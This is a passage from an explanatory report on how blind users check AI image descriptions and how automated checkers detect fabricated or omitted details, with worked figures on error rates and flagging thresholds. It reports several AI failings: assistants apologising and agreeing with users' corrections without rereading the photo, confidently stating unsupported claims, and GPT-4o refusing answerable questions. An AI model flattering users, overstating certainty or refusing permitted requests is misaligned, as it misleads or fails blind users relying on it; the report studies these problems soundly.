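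The pattern reversed for AI captions of speech, which 50% of disabled users rated "mostly accurate", compared with 59% of nondisabled users. But 473 of the 527 disabled caption users could hear, so most of them could compare the captions with the speech. Their lower ratings are weak evidence about people who cannot, and don't show that deaf people are more sceptical of captions than blind people are of descriptions.

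In the caption results, disabled users who could hear were nearly three times as likely as nondisabled users to report a harmful caption error (57 of 473, compared with 14 of 315), although both groups could hear the speaker. Differences in how much people depend on a tool, and what they use it for, may therefore explain part of the gap for image descriptions too.

### Deciding when to check

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, 25 totally blind and one with low vision, about how they verify and contest AI output. Participants learned what to expect from apps by trying them on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands the bar did not sell. Several advised new users to experiment where a mistake would do no damage.

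Blind users check selectively. Das's *From Practice to Perception* reports interviews with 19 blind users of chatbots and image description tools. Some trusted the output at least 99% of the time and checked it only when the matter was financial, medical or professional, or when an answer "seems fishy". A believable mistake about something that seemed unimportant would therefore go unchecked. One participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues trusted an app to read text from packaging because they assumed it would not invent information.

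### Touch and smell

Touch can reveal that an app has misidentified an object. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping of a package that an app had described as possibly an ice pop or ice cream bar. Another disputed the colour given for a shirt because the fabric felt like that of a different shirt. Sound and weight can also help. For example, a tin of beans and a tin of corn sound different when shaken. Smell could distinguish dill from oregano, although the reader may have to open the jar.

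These checks take seconds and require no help from anyone else, but they reveal almost nothing about print. Coke and Diet Coke come in cans of the same shape and weight, and Hong and Kacorri attribute much of the low detection rate to such pairs. By touch, a blind reader cannot tell 100 mg from 200 mg when the boxes feel identical, or confirm anything about a street sign or a photo on a screen.

### Context

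Blind readers can use context to catch answers that make no sense. People who often use text recognition learn its usual mistakes, such as "dot corn" for "dot com" or "Heetos" for "Cheetos", and correct them almost without thinking. But they have to know roughly what the answer should be, so this works best when the description adds little to what they already know.

Checking against context fails when the false answer is plausible. One participant told Alharbi and colleagues that Seeing AI had turned "10/01" on some paperwork into a deadline of October 1st, when the date was January 10th. Both dates are plausible deadlines, so nothing in the sentence would have revealed the error. Readers also cannot detect most omissions from context. The same participant complained that the app read out the questions on a form but did not mention the blank spaces for the answers.

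Context can also make a reader doubt a true description. Be My AI described a vending machine in a school staff room. A participant thought this was odd because they had never come across one in a staff room, so they asked a colleague, who confirmed it was there.

### Retaking the photo and asking again

A second photo can expose errors caused by blur, glare or bad framing. If the answer changes, at least one version is wrong or incomplete. In Hong and Kacorri's experiment, when the app answered "Don't know", participants usually turned the object to show another side. One participant compared results and noticed an error, because the app had called both flavours of sparkling water apricot.

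Each attempt takes time, and nine of the 12 participants had difficulty framing a photo. If the answer changes, that does not show which version is right. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it is correct, because the same model may repeat its mistake.

Retaking photos can encourage users to blame themselves. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that participants often attributed minor errors to their camera position or lighting instead of the model. In the interviews Das describes, one person thought Be My AI had confused someone's left and right hands because the image had not uploaded correctly. Such explanations are sometimes true, since flawed photos cause many errors, but a user who always accepts them will not learn which errors the model makes with good photos.

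Some users ask the app follow-up questions about the same photo. Das gives the example of a man who received a description of a black Rottweiler guide dog. When he asked whether the dog was really a Rottweiler, the app repeated that it was. When he asked for proof that it was a guide dog, the app replied that it was not sure, which showed that the original description had been unjustifiably certain.

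Challenging an answer is no more reliable. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, and the app still called it a hiking pole. Another told the app that it had misread a phone extension and received an apology. An apology does not show that the app has read the photo correctly, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Some participants thought such corrections could improve the system, but others did not want constant requests for feedback, and one thought companies should pay users for it.

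### A second app

Comparing descriptions from two apps can expose a mistake that only one of them makes. Participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues compared AI tools when checking descriptions, and for medication labels and medical reports they preferred to use several tools or ask a sighted person. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) describes a system that makes such comparisons for the user.

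Agreement between apps is convincing only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two apps each misread one label in five. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one label in 25, and they will rarely give the same wrong answer. If they run on the same model, they could give the same wrong answer on nearly one label in five. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that both Seeing AI and Be My AI have used models like GPT-4V, so different apps may still make the same errors.

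When two apps disagree, a blind user can tell that something is wrong but not what. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room, and one app described a clock while the other described a hat. The second app may also be unsuited to the task. Another participant could tell that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but could not use Seeing AI to check because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

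The participant with the phone extension called the number that Be My AI had given them, and reached the school counsellor instead of hearing their own phone ring. This was a better test because the result did not depend on any model's reading of the photo. Acting on the output is a sensible way to check a phone number, but not the dose of a medicine.

### Asking a sighted person

A sighted person can find fabrications, misreadings and omissions, including ones the user had no reason to suspect. In the diary study, a participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it.

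Sighted help is not always available, and asking for it has social costs. The woman in MacLeod and colleagues' study who had her daughter check photos said her daughter grew increasingly exasperated. Only three of Hong and Kacorri's 12 participants had sighted people nearby review the photos they took, and only one used a remote service. Privacy is also a concern. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60% of users would rather have sensitive information read by AI than by a person if the tool did not save or share the images. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users preferred the AI.

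A sighted person with only the photo may not be able to answer either. In the collection that Huh and colleagues used, crowdworkers had marked 230 of the 600 questions as unanswerable, but experienced describers answered 99 of them. The describers failed to answer 61 of the 370 that crowdworkers had considered answerable, sometimes because they did not recognise the object.

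## Giving blind readers something to check against

Blind readers who compare descriptions from several apps have to run each app in turn and remember its answer. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated the comparison. Their prototype collects nine descriptions of a photo and tells the reader where they differ, though the reader still cannot check any claim against the photo.

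### Comparing nine descriptions

The user uploads a photo and types a question. The prototype sends both to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three times each. Repeating a request shows how much one model's answers vary, since its output is partly random, and using three models shows how answers differ between them. The prototype can also paraphrase the question. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, the answer was that they didn't really match. When they asked whether the clothes went well with each other, the answer was that the clothes were a fairly standard casual combination.

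Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then splits the descriptions into single claims, such as "the shirt is red". It merges claims that differ only in wording ("red shirt" and "crimson top") and joins conflicting claims with "or", producing one long description that marks every conflict. One example describes a coffee table with a top made of marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%), where the percentages are shares of the nine descriptions. All three descriptions from GPT-4o and two from Gemini gave marble, while all three from Claude gave glass. Someone who had asked only Claude three times would have heard "glass" each time and had no reason to doubt it.

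Finally, the prototype condenses the long description into a summary of agreements, disagreements and unique mentions (details that only one model gave).

When only one model mentions a detail, the other models may have left it out or that model may have made it up, and the summary does not show which. When blind people tested the prototype, one of them learned from a single model that the subject of a test photo was out of focus. He thought he would probably have missed this if he had used only ChatGPT, which he relied on to choose photos for social media.

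### What participants flagged

Fifteen blind people tested the prototype, nine totally blind and six with some light perception. Each went through nine photos, three with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the merged description and summary. They had up to four minutes per photo to flag claims that were probably false, impossible to confirm from the photo, or matters of opinion. The researchers then checked these flags against the photos.

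| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per photo | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags on false claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Correct flags on guesses | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Incorrect flags | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions and irrelevant remarks | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

When opinions and irrelevant remarks are excluded, 18 of 23 flags were correct with one description (78%), 69 of 86 with the list (80%) and 91 of 104 with the summary (88%). The first percentage is imprecise because it is based on only 23 flags, and two fewer incorrect flags would have raised it to 86%.

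The summary helped most with false claims. Correct flags on these rose from 7 to 63, while correct flags on guesses rose from 11 to 28. Participants with one description had little to check it against. They flagged 13 of the 24 claims because the description lacked detail and five because the wording sounded uncertain, but a false claim can be both detailed and confidently worded. Participants with several descriptions made about 95% of their flags because they noticed an inconsistency.

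Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the summary as with one description, but their detection rate may have risen by less, because nine descriptions are likely to contain more unreliable claims than one. Chen and colleagues did not report how many unreliable claims there were. Participants correctly flagged an average of 0.40 claims per photo with one description and 2.02 with the summary. If one description contained two unreliable claims and the nine together contained ten (invented numbers), participants would have found about 20% in both cases.

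A correct flag also doesn't mean that the participant knew the truth, because choosing between conflicting descriptions takes other evidence. One participant pointed out that when models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, he could hold the bottle to find out, and would then distrust the model that got it wrong. Getting the shape wrong is a reasonable warning about a model, but a model that gets the shape right can still misread the dose.

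Chen and colleagues also chose photos that were likely to produce disagreement. Three were hard for models to interpret, such as a map covered in numbers and the dial of a washing machine. Three were poor photos, including one of pills, and three involved matters of taste, such as whether an outfit matched. Descriptions of a clear photo of a soup tin would probably conflict less, and a larger share of their differences might be trivial.

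Eleven of the 15 participants ranked the summary first. Thirteen complained that the list contained too much information, since a screen reader user has to hear the descriptions one after another and remember the details. Even the summary takes longer than a single description, and a user has to send the photo to three companies. The summary may suit high-stakes tasks better than everyday ones. When participants could choose their own images, 14 of the 18 they tried were for tasks the researchers classed as high-stakes, such as reading a medicine label or following the path of a tornado.

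### When all the models are wrong

One participant said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure". Microsoft's *HEARING IS BELIEVING* had reported a similar effect with Caption Crawler, a tool that finds existing captions for an image elsewhere on the web and lets the user hear several. Users became more confident that the captions were accurate when they tended to agree. But descriptions can agree and still be wrong, because two websites may have copied the same caption or two models may have misread the same smudge.

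Suppose three models read the dose on medicine labels, and each gets it wrong in 10% of photos. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one photo in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Even when all three are wrong, they might give different doses, which would alert the reader.

Now suppose that in 8% of photos a blurred digit causes all three models to make the same error. Each model still has an error rate of 10%, and its remaining errors are independent of the others'.

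| Out of 1,000 photos | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three correct | 729 | 861 |
| Models disagree | 270 | 59 |
| All three give the same wrong dose | At most 1 | 80 |
| Share of agreed doses that are wrong | About 0.1% | 8.5% |

Each model makes 100 errors, but in the second case all three give the same wrong answer in 80 of them, so comparing their answers would not reveal those errors. A reader who used one model would get a wrong dose 10% of the time. A reader who consulted all three and trusted only unanimous answers would still get one 8.5% of the time, so the extra descriptions would help very little. The models would also disagree much less often, which could make them seem more reliable.

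Nobody has established where real apps fall between these cases, but there is reason to expect some shared errors. In the test by Garg and colleagues, all four models did much worse on flawed photos than on clear ones, so they probably made errors on many of the same photos. Agreement hides an error only when the models give the same wrong answer, which can happen even when error rates are low. If newer models read clear labels almost perfectly, most of their remaining errors may involve labels that are hard for every model.

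The percentages in the prototype have the same limitation. "Marble (56%)" means that five of nine descriptions mentioned marble, not that there is a 56% chance that marble is correct. If every model misread a dose in the same way, the wrong dose would appear with 100% support.

### Calibrated trust and general distrust

A reader's trust is *calibrated* if it is high for reliable claims and low for unreliable ones. In a study where many of the descriptions contain errors, the average trust rating would fall whether an aid improved calibration or made readers more suspicious of everything. Researchers therefore need to know how often readers reject true claims as well as false ones.

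Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment provides a useful baseline, in which participants rejected about half of the wrong answers but only about 4% of the correct ones. Both figures matter when judging an aid, because someone who rejects every answer catches all the errors but gets no use from the app. If an aid raised both figures by 30 percentage points, to 80% and 34%, readers would catch many more errors but would also reject a third of the correct answers. If it raised the first figure to 80% and left the second at 4%, readers would be better at telling true from false.

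Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the summary helped participants tell unreliable claims from reliable ones. If it had only made them more suspicious, they would have flagged more claims at random, and the share of correct flags would have roughly matched the share of unreliable claims in the text. With the summary, 88% of flags were correct, which random flagging would be unlikely to produce unless most of the claims were unreliable. Still, one participant flagged a true claim about Romania on the map because only some models mentioned it. The models had picked out different numbers from a crowded image.

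The fall in perceived reliability from 5.78 to 3.93 is harder to interpret. Before the study, participants rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then rated single descriptions of these deliberately difficult photos higher, at 5.78 on average, which suggests that they were overconfident and some fall was appropriate. But the study did not include clear photos with accurate descriptions for comparison. If ratings for those had fallen just as far, the summary would have been creating general distrust.

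General distrust can be reasonable. When a wrong dose could be dangerous and a reader can easily phone a pharmacist, they may be right to check every label, including the many that the app reads correctly. Being as cautious about the colour of a cushion would waste time.

### Exploring an image by touch

Lee, Herskovitz and colleagues (2022) designed the *ImageExplorer* app to encourage users to be skeptical of imperfect AI-generated image captions. The app gives a caption and a list of objects, and users can then move a finger across the screen to hear what is at each point. According to the University of Michigan, a second layer gives the parts of an object when the user wants more detail.

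The app combines several models, including one that finds objects and another that reads text, so a user can compare the caption with the other models' results. *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls* (France, 2023) shows a photo correctly captioned "a couple of women walk down a sidewalk". The object finder also detected an older woman and two older men on benches, so a user exploring the photo by touch could learn about people the caption omitted.

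The same photo shows why failing to find an object is weak evidence against a caption. The object finder did not outline the sidewalk in the photo, so a user who felt around for it and found nothing might wrongly conclude that the caption was false. France also reports that different tools in the app sometimes give conflicting information, which raises the same difficulty as conflicting descriptions.

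Anhong Guo, who led the app's development, told France that the 2022 results showed users making "more informed judgements" of caption accuracy. That would mean they got better at telling accurate captions from inaccurate ones. *Beyond Being Accurate* describes the result as greater scepticism towards AI errors, which could also come from distrusting captions in general.

Exploring images by touch also takes effort. *ImageExplorer Deployment* (2024) notes that touch interfaces may take longer and be more mentally demanding than text. Over 12 months, 371 users of the public app uploaded 651 images, an average of fewer than two each. These figures don't show why people stopped, but few of them can have used the app as a routine check.

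### Confidence and photo-quality warnings

An app can also tell the reader how likely a description is to be wrong. The 2017 experiment on caption wording found only small effects on trust, and this approach is hard to apply to current models. As Chen and colleagues point out, many commercial models do not provide a confidence score, and a single score for a paragraph cannot distinguish a reliable claim ("a bar chart") from an unreliable one (the exact value of the highest bar).

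Readers also use the wording as a sign of confidence. One participant considered a description of a graph very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Another was puzzled by a description that correctly said an object "appears to be" a baseball card but then named the team as the Phillies without qualification, when the card showed a member of the Padres. Hedging helps readers tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones only if models hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong. Adding "this may be inaccurate" to every description would not help.

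A warning about the photo can be more informative. *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) describes such warnings in an app that users train with photos of their own belongings. The app reported in real time whether the object was cropped or too small, whether the photo was blurred and whether it included a hand. Twelve blind people tried it at home, and the warnings were sometimes wrong.

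In the results from Garg and colleagues, a warning that perfectly identified flawed photos would have accompanied 284 of GPT-4.1's 295 incorrect captions (96%) and 846 of its 1,564 correct ones (54%). These shares depend on the mix of photos in the test, but they suggest that such a warning would be informative but would also cast doubt on many correct captions.

A photo-quality warning has an advantage over a general statement of doubt because the user can fix the problem by taking another photo, which makes more sense than rejecting the caption. A blind photographer who hears "The left side of the label is out of frame" knows which way to move the phone. But a description can be wrong even without a warning. GPT-4.1 failed on 11 of the clear photos when Garg and colleagues asked it only to identify products.

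### Asking about what the description left out

A follow-up question can draw out details that a description omitted, but only if the reader thinks to ask. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with ten blind and low-vision people learning about digital 3D models, which are hard to explore without sight unless someone prints them.

The researchers kept false descriptions out of the experiment by preparing scripts and checking them for accuracy. A sighted researcher played an AI assistant, opening with an overview and answering questions using only the script. Participants used modelling clay to show what they had understood, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then asked for a change to the model as if they were instructing an AI.

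Two participants rated their confidence at the maximum for both of their models, but a sighted researcher gave all four of their clay replicas a 1, the lowest score in the study, for both the parts and the overall structure. Another participant rated their confidence at 2 but got a 6 for structure. These scores are rough, because one person assigned them and a poor replica may reflect difficulty with clay. But they show that confidence can be a poor guide to understanding even when every description is true, so an aid that only exposes false claims would not be enough.

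Many gaps became apparent only when participants tried to change something. Six of the ten were unsure what to ask for because they did not know whether the model already had a feature that might conflict with their idea. One wanted to give a dragon claws but did not know whether it already had them. A sighted reader would have found nothing false in the script, but it had not mentioned claws, so the participant's replica had none.

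Half the participants had difficulty working out what to ask. Kim and colleagues distinguish two versions of this problem. In a *completeness failure*, the description lacks a detail the user needs. In a *navigation failure*, the system could supply the detail, but the user doesn't know it exists and so never reaches it. Follow-up questions cannot fix a completeness failure if the system has no access to the detail. They can fix a navigation failure, but an app could do more by asking about the user's task at the start. Someone who plans to change the lettering on a sign needs to hear about the lettering before the shape of the base. Kim and colleagues also recommend that systems state what they cannot access, so that users can distinguish a detail the system left out from one that isn't there.

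Five participants devised a useful test of their own, describing a feature in their own words and asking whether they had it right. One asked, for example, whether a tail was attached to an animal's back. Kim and colleagues argue that readers can also check two descriptions of the same feature against each other, such as one in geometric terms and one comparing it to a familiar object. If both produce the same mental picture, that is evidence that the description is correct.

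This is stronger evidence that the reader has understood than that the system is right. If a model mistakes a cone for a cylinder, it could describe a cylinder geometrically and then compare it to a tin can, and the two descriptions would agree. The experiment could not test this, because its scripts were accurate and the researchers declined to answer when a script lacked the information. Kim and colleagues expect that an AI would probably make up an answer instead.

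### When to call a sighted person

Calling a sighted volunteer is the only one of these aids in which another person looks at the photo. Since volunteers' time is limited, an app could suggest calling one only when its descriptions conflict. In the invented example where most errors are shared, this rule would send 59 of 1,000 photos to a volunteer and miss 80 wrong doses. A rule based on the task would avoid this, for instance by suggesting a sighted check for every medicine label, whether or not the descriptions agree.

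The volunteer may also have to correct a misunderstanding left by the AI description. Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2018), in *Evaluating and Complementing Vision-to-Language Technology for People who are Blind*, studied conversations between users and sighted assistants about images with AI captions. The captions often hindered users' understanding so much that even these conversations could not repair it. Caption models have improved greatly since 2018, but a fluent, plausible error could be even harder to correct than a crude one. A volunteer could reduce this risk by looking at the photo and answering the user's question before hearing the AI description.

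## Checking image descriptions by machine

Volunteers can check only a small share of AI descriptions, but software can compare every description with its image before anyone reads it. Older methods gave the whole description a single score, and most could not detect a wrong dose. Newer methods check each claim separately and find more errors, but they still miss many and flag true statements.

### Word overlap

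Researchers traditionally scored a caption by comparing it with captions that people had written for the same image. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) lists five standard measures of this kind: BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE. Most of them reward shared words or phrases. BLEU-4, for example, calculates the share of a caption's single words that also occur in the human captions, does the same for its two-, three- and four-word sequences, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalises captions that are too short.

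Suppose a person has transcribed a medicine label as "8 mg tablets. Take with food. Use as directed by your doctor." The table shows how two AI captions score against that text, ignoring punctuation.

| Caption | Correct? | Words shared | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6 mg tablets. Take with food. Use as directed by your doctor." | No | 11 of 12 | 0.90 |
| "Each tablet contains 8 mg. Follow your doctor's instructions and take them with a meal." | Yes | 5 of 15 | 0 |

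The first score is the fourth root of 11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9. The second is zero because the correct caption shares no three-word sequence with the transcription. Measures that recognise synonyms would give the second caption a higher score, but the wrong digit in the first would still be only one word in twelve. Garg and colleagues warn that captions can pass a comparison with a reference text even when they contain serious errors or lack critical information. The comparison is also impossible for a photo a user has just taken, because nobody has written a reference.

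### Invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure called CHAIR that counts invented objects directly. It has two versions:

- CHAIR<sub>i</sub> = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIR<sub>s</sub> = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

In one example, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the image had no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33. CIDEr gave this caption a higher score (0.87) than a correct caption that mentioned only the woman and the phone (0.54). Training models to increase their CIDEr scores often made them invent more objects.

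CHAIR needs a list of what is in the image, and Rohrbach and colleagues limited it to 80 kinds of everyday object that people had already labelled in a public photo collection. If a photo shows a bottle of 8 mg tablets on a table, the caption "a bottle of 6 mg tablets on a table" gets a perfect score of 0, because the photo contains a bottle and a table. A caption can also score well by mentioning very little. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports CHAIR alongside recall, the share of the objects present that the caption mentions.

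The wording of the request also affects the result. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption" of each image and then for "a brief description". The share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the average length rose from 64 to 91 words.

Li and colleagues proposed asking yes/no questions instead, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In their test, POPE, half the questions concern objects that are in the photo. The other half concern absent objects, which are either chosen at random, common in the whole photo collection, or likely to appear alongside something in the photo. A model that relies on which objects usually appear together might wrongly answer yes to a chair because the photo shows a dining table.

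When asked whether particular objects were in an image, with the absent objects chosen at random, LLaVA answered yes 95.4% of the time and was right 54.4% of the time. These figures imply that it said yes to almost every object that was present and to about 91% of those that were not. An app could turn the claims in a description into similar questions, but a checker that said yes as often as LLaVA would approve nearly all of them. Anyone choosing a checker therefore has to test it on false claims as well as true ones.

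### CLIPScore and blind readers' ratings

CLIPScore needs neither a human caption nor a list of objects. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, which converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors. The vectors point in similar directions if the image and text go together. For a caption vector **c** and an image vector **v**, the score is

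CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0).

Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 captions a minute on one consumer graphics card. They tested the score on pairs of captions that differed in one noun, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle", and the correct caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs. But an app usually has only one caption to judge, which is harder than choosing the better of two.

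The score is also poorly suited to small print, because this version of CLIP works with images of 224 by 224 pixels. In a square photo 3,000 pixels wide, a digit 60 pixels across would shrink to about 4 pixels.

Hessel and colleagues reported a high correlation between CLIPScore and quality ratings of alt text on Twitter. Kreiss and colleagues got a different result when they compared CLIPScore with the ratings from their Wikipedia study, in which 59 sighted people had also rated descriptions. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation with overall quality was 0.08 for the blind and low-vision raters and 0.14 for sighted raters who had seen the image. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

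CLIPScore was still sensitive to whether a description belonged to the image. Its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when Kreiss and colleagues paired descriptions with images at random. The score could help a publisher find alt text attached to the wrong picture, but it is of little use for deciding which of two true descriptions is more useful.

Kreiss and colleagues then added the article to the calculation, so that a description scores higher for resembling the article and for resembling what the image adds to it. The correlations rose to 0.20 for blind and low-vision raters and 0.33 for sighted raters, but both are still weak.

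SPURTS scores the style of a description without using the image, so it cannot detect errors such as an incorrect dose. It correlated with blind and low-vision people's overall ratings, mainly because longer descriptions scored higher on both. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in the ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 16.6%.

### Checking each claim

A vision-language model can check a description one claim at a time. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) includes instructions for doing this without a human caption. The model splits the description into claims that each state one fact, compares each claim with the image, and marks it as supported, fabricated or uncertain. "A box of 6 mg tablets on a wooden table" becomes separate claims about the box, the tablets, their strength and the table, so the model can mark a wrong strength as fabricated even when the other three claims are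 correct.

When *ClaimDiff-RL* compares models' captions with human ones, it counts a claim as fabricated only if the image contradicts it, and lets ambiguous claims pass. This gives a cautious estimate of how often models make things up. It would be a bad rule for a medicine label, because a misread digit is most likely where the print is too blurred to prove it wrong.

A publisher can send any claim that fails the check or remains uncertain to a reviewer, but an app has to decide immediately what to do with it. Deleting "6 mg" removes a possible error, but the user then doesn't get the strength or know that the app tried to read it. Telling the user that the strength could not be confirmed takes a few more words and gives them a reason to take another photo.

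### Agreement with people

Some AI judges almost always agree with people, but on easier tasks than checking a description. When GPT-4 labelled answers for fabrication in *HALP* (2026), it matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.5-Flash agreed with a human on 95.5% of 200 answers about whether objects were present.

*ClaimDiff-RL* comes closer to the task. Three experts examined about 300 labels that Gemini 3 Pro had given to claims and missing facts, and judged 87% correct. But they checked only labels the model had produced, so the 87% does not measure how many errors the model overlooked.

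*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) measured both *misses* (errors that the checker fails to flag) and *false alarms* (correct statements that it flags). People labelled about 104,000 sentences as correct or incorrect, most of them from AI captions of web photos. Models then scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the image.

The benchmark reports how often a checker gives a correct sentence a higher score than an incorrect one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect checker 100. Averaged over eight caption models, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 79.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) 77.9 and GPT-4o 65.9. Two older CLIP-type models scored about 52.

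Better caption models made errors that were harder to find. Only 6.5% of the sentences in GPT-5's captions were wrong, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.8 when checking them, compared with 87.4 on captions from the older CogVLM. Checkers also tended to miss their own errors, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2 on its own captions. Using another company's model as the checker did not solve the problem, since GPT-5 scored only 60.4 on the same captions.

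Checkers were weakest on the number of objects and the direction something faces. They also gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, correct or not, even though they scored each sentence separately. Saito and colleagues suggest this is because general opening sentences are common in training data. This bias could be a problem for product descriptions, which often name the product first.

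One of their experiments shows how many correct sentences a strict filter can discard. They used Llama 4 to score GPT-4o's sentences, 8.2% of which were wrong, and kept the best-scoring fifth, of which 5.0% were wrong. For every 1,000 sentences, the filter therefore removed about 72 of the 82 errors, along with 728 of the 918 correct sentences. This is acceptable when collecting training data, where sentences are plentiful, but a reader would lose most of the description.

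Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder still. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built systems to mark errors in answers about images, in four languages. A system's score was the number of characters marked by both the system and people, divided by the number marked by either. If a person marks six characters and a system marks those six and six more, the score is 0.5. The best average score across the four languages was 0.51.

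The systems also flagged too few answers. Depending on the language, people found no errors in 15.5–25.5% of the answers, while the systems found none in 30.7–46.0%. The systems must therefore have missed every error in some answers.

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes the system that led in French, Italian and Chinese. It combines five judges built on four families of models, and the team trained some of the judges on different samples to make their errors less alike. Each judge marks doubtful words and gives a confidence level, which an app could use to decide which of those words to mention.

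Neither HalDec-Bench nor SHROOM-Visions uses photos taken by blind people. Checkers would probably do worse on those photos, because blur and bad framing affect models that check descriptions as well as models that write them.

### Finding what is missing

A checker can detect a fabrication by searching the image for what the description mentions, such as a bench. To find an omission, it first has to work out what the description should have mentioned, and then decide whether the reader needs it. HalDec-Bench and SHROOM-Visions mark errors only in words that appear in the description, so a checker could get a perfect score on both without detecting a single omission.

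*ClaimDiff-RL* measures how closely Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 agree when they count the fabrications and missing facts in 480 captions. Without a human caption to compare against, their counts had a correlation of 0.38 for fabrications and 0.28 for missing facts. With one, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.33. The human caption improved agreement less on missing facts, even though it gave both models the same details to look for.

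Under the instructions for checking without a human caption, the model lists the important facts that are clearly visible, ignoring minor background details, and checks whether the description covers them. Without information about why someone took the photo, the model may treat a small expiry date as minor. It will also leave out any warning it can't read.

Training a model on a single score for the whole caption makes omissions worse. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, models trained this way fabricated less but left out more facts, and their captions became much shorter. Counting fabrications and omissions separately reveals this trade-off.

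Questions based on readers' needs give the checker a better list. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, people used AI to read food and medicine labels, check allergens and find expiry dates, and the missing information they noticed included brand names and ingredients. For a medicine box, a developer could prepare these questions:

- What is the medicine called, and how strong is it?
- How and when should someone take it?
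- What warnings are on the box?
- When does it expire?

One model then answers the questions using only the description, and another answers them using only the photo. Suppose the description is "8 mg tablets. Use as directed by your doctor." The first model cannot determine whether to take the tablets with food, but the second finds "Take with food" on the label, so the description omits this instruction. If neither model can find the expiry date, it may be on another side of the box, and the app can prompt the user to turn it. If the models give different strengths, at least one answer is wrong.

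*ClaimDiff-RL* mentions an earlier method, CapRL, that similarly scores captions by whether a language model can answer questions about the image from the caption alone. The value of the test depends on the questions. For example, the list above has no question about a torn safety seal, so it would not reveal that a description had left one out. Developers could add a question to the list whenever a user has to ask a follow-up.

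### Declining to answer

Some photos do not show the information the user needs. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of 265 photos of medicine packages taken by blind people, only 46% of which were legible. An app that declined whenever the package was illegible would refuse about 143 of the 265 requests. That would prevent many invented doses, but the people asking would still not know what was in the package.

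More than 45% of the survey's respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label. If the AI refused, they could take another photo or call someone, but they might also guess from the shape of the box, which could be riskier than a cautious partial answer.

Unnecessary refusals have the same drawback without the benefit. GPT-4o sometimes refused unnecessarily in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, who identified these cases by first judging whether each photo contained enough evidence to answer the question. They treated a question as unanswerable if the photo was too blurred, taken too close or missing necessary context. A test of refusals needs this step because a model that refused every question would otherwise seem perfectly safe.

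*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training models to decline to answer when an image gives them no basis for an answer, using blank images and images unrelated to the question. The judge assessing the answers reads a caption of at most twelve words that names the kind of image and its main subject but omits any text. The caption is enough to recognise that an answer about a blank image has no basis, but not to tell whether a digit on a real label is an 8 or a 6. Success on blank images is therefore weak evidence that a model will decline when a label is blurred.

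An app could read out the name and the instructions, say that the strength is illegible, and explain how to hold the box for the next photo, rather than refuse the whole request. The user would still get the reliable information, without a guess at the strength.

### Choosing when to flag

A checker that flags more claims catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, perhaps the minute it takes to retake a photo, and let a miss cost *R* units. If the probability that a claim is wrong is *p*, leaving it unflagged costs *p* × *R* on average, while flagging it costs 1 − *p*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

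*p* > 1 / (*R* + 1).

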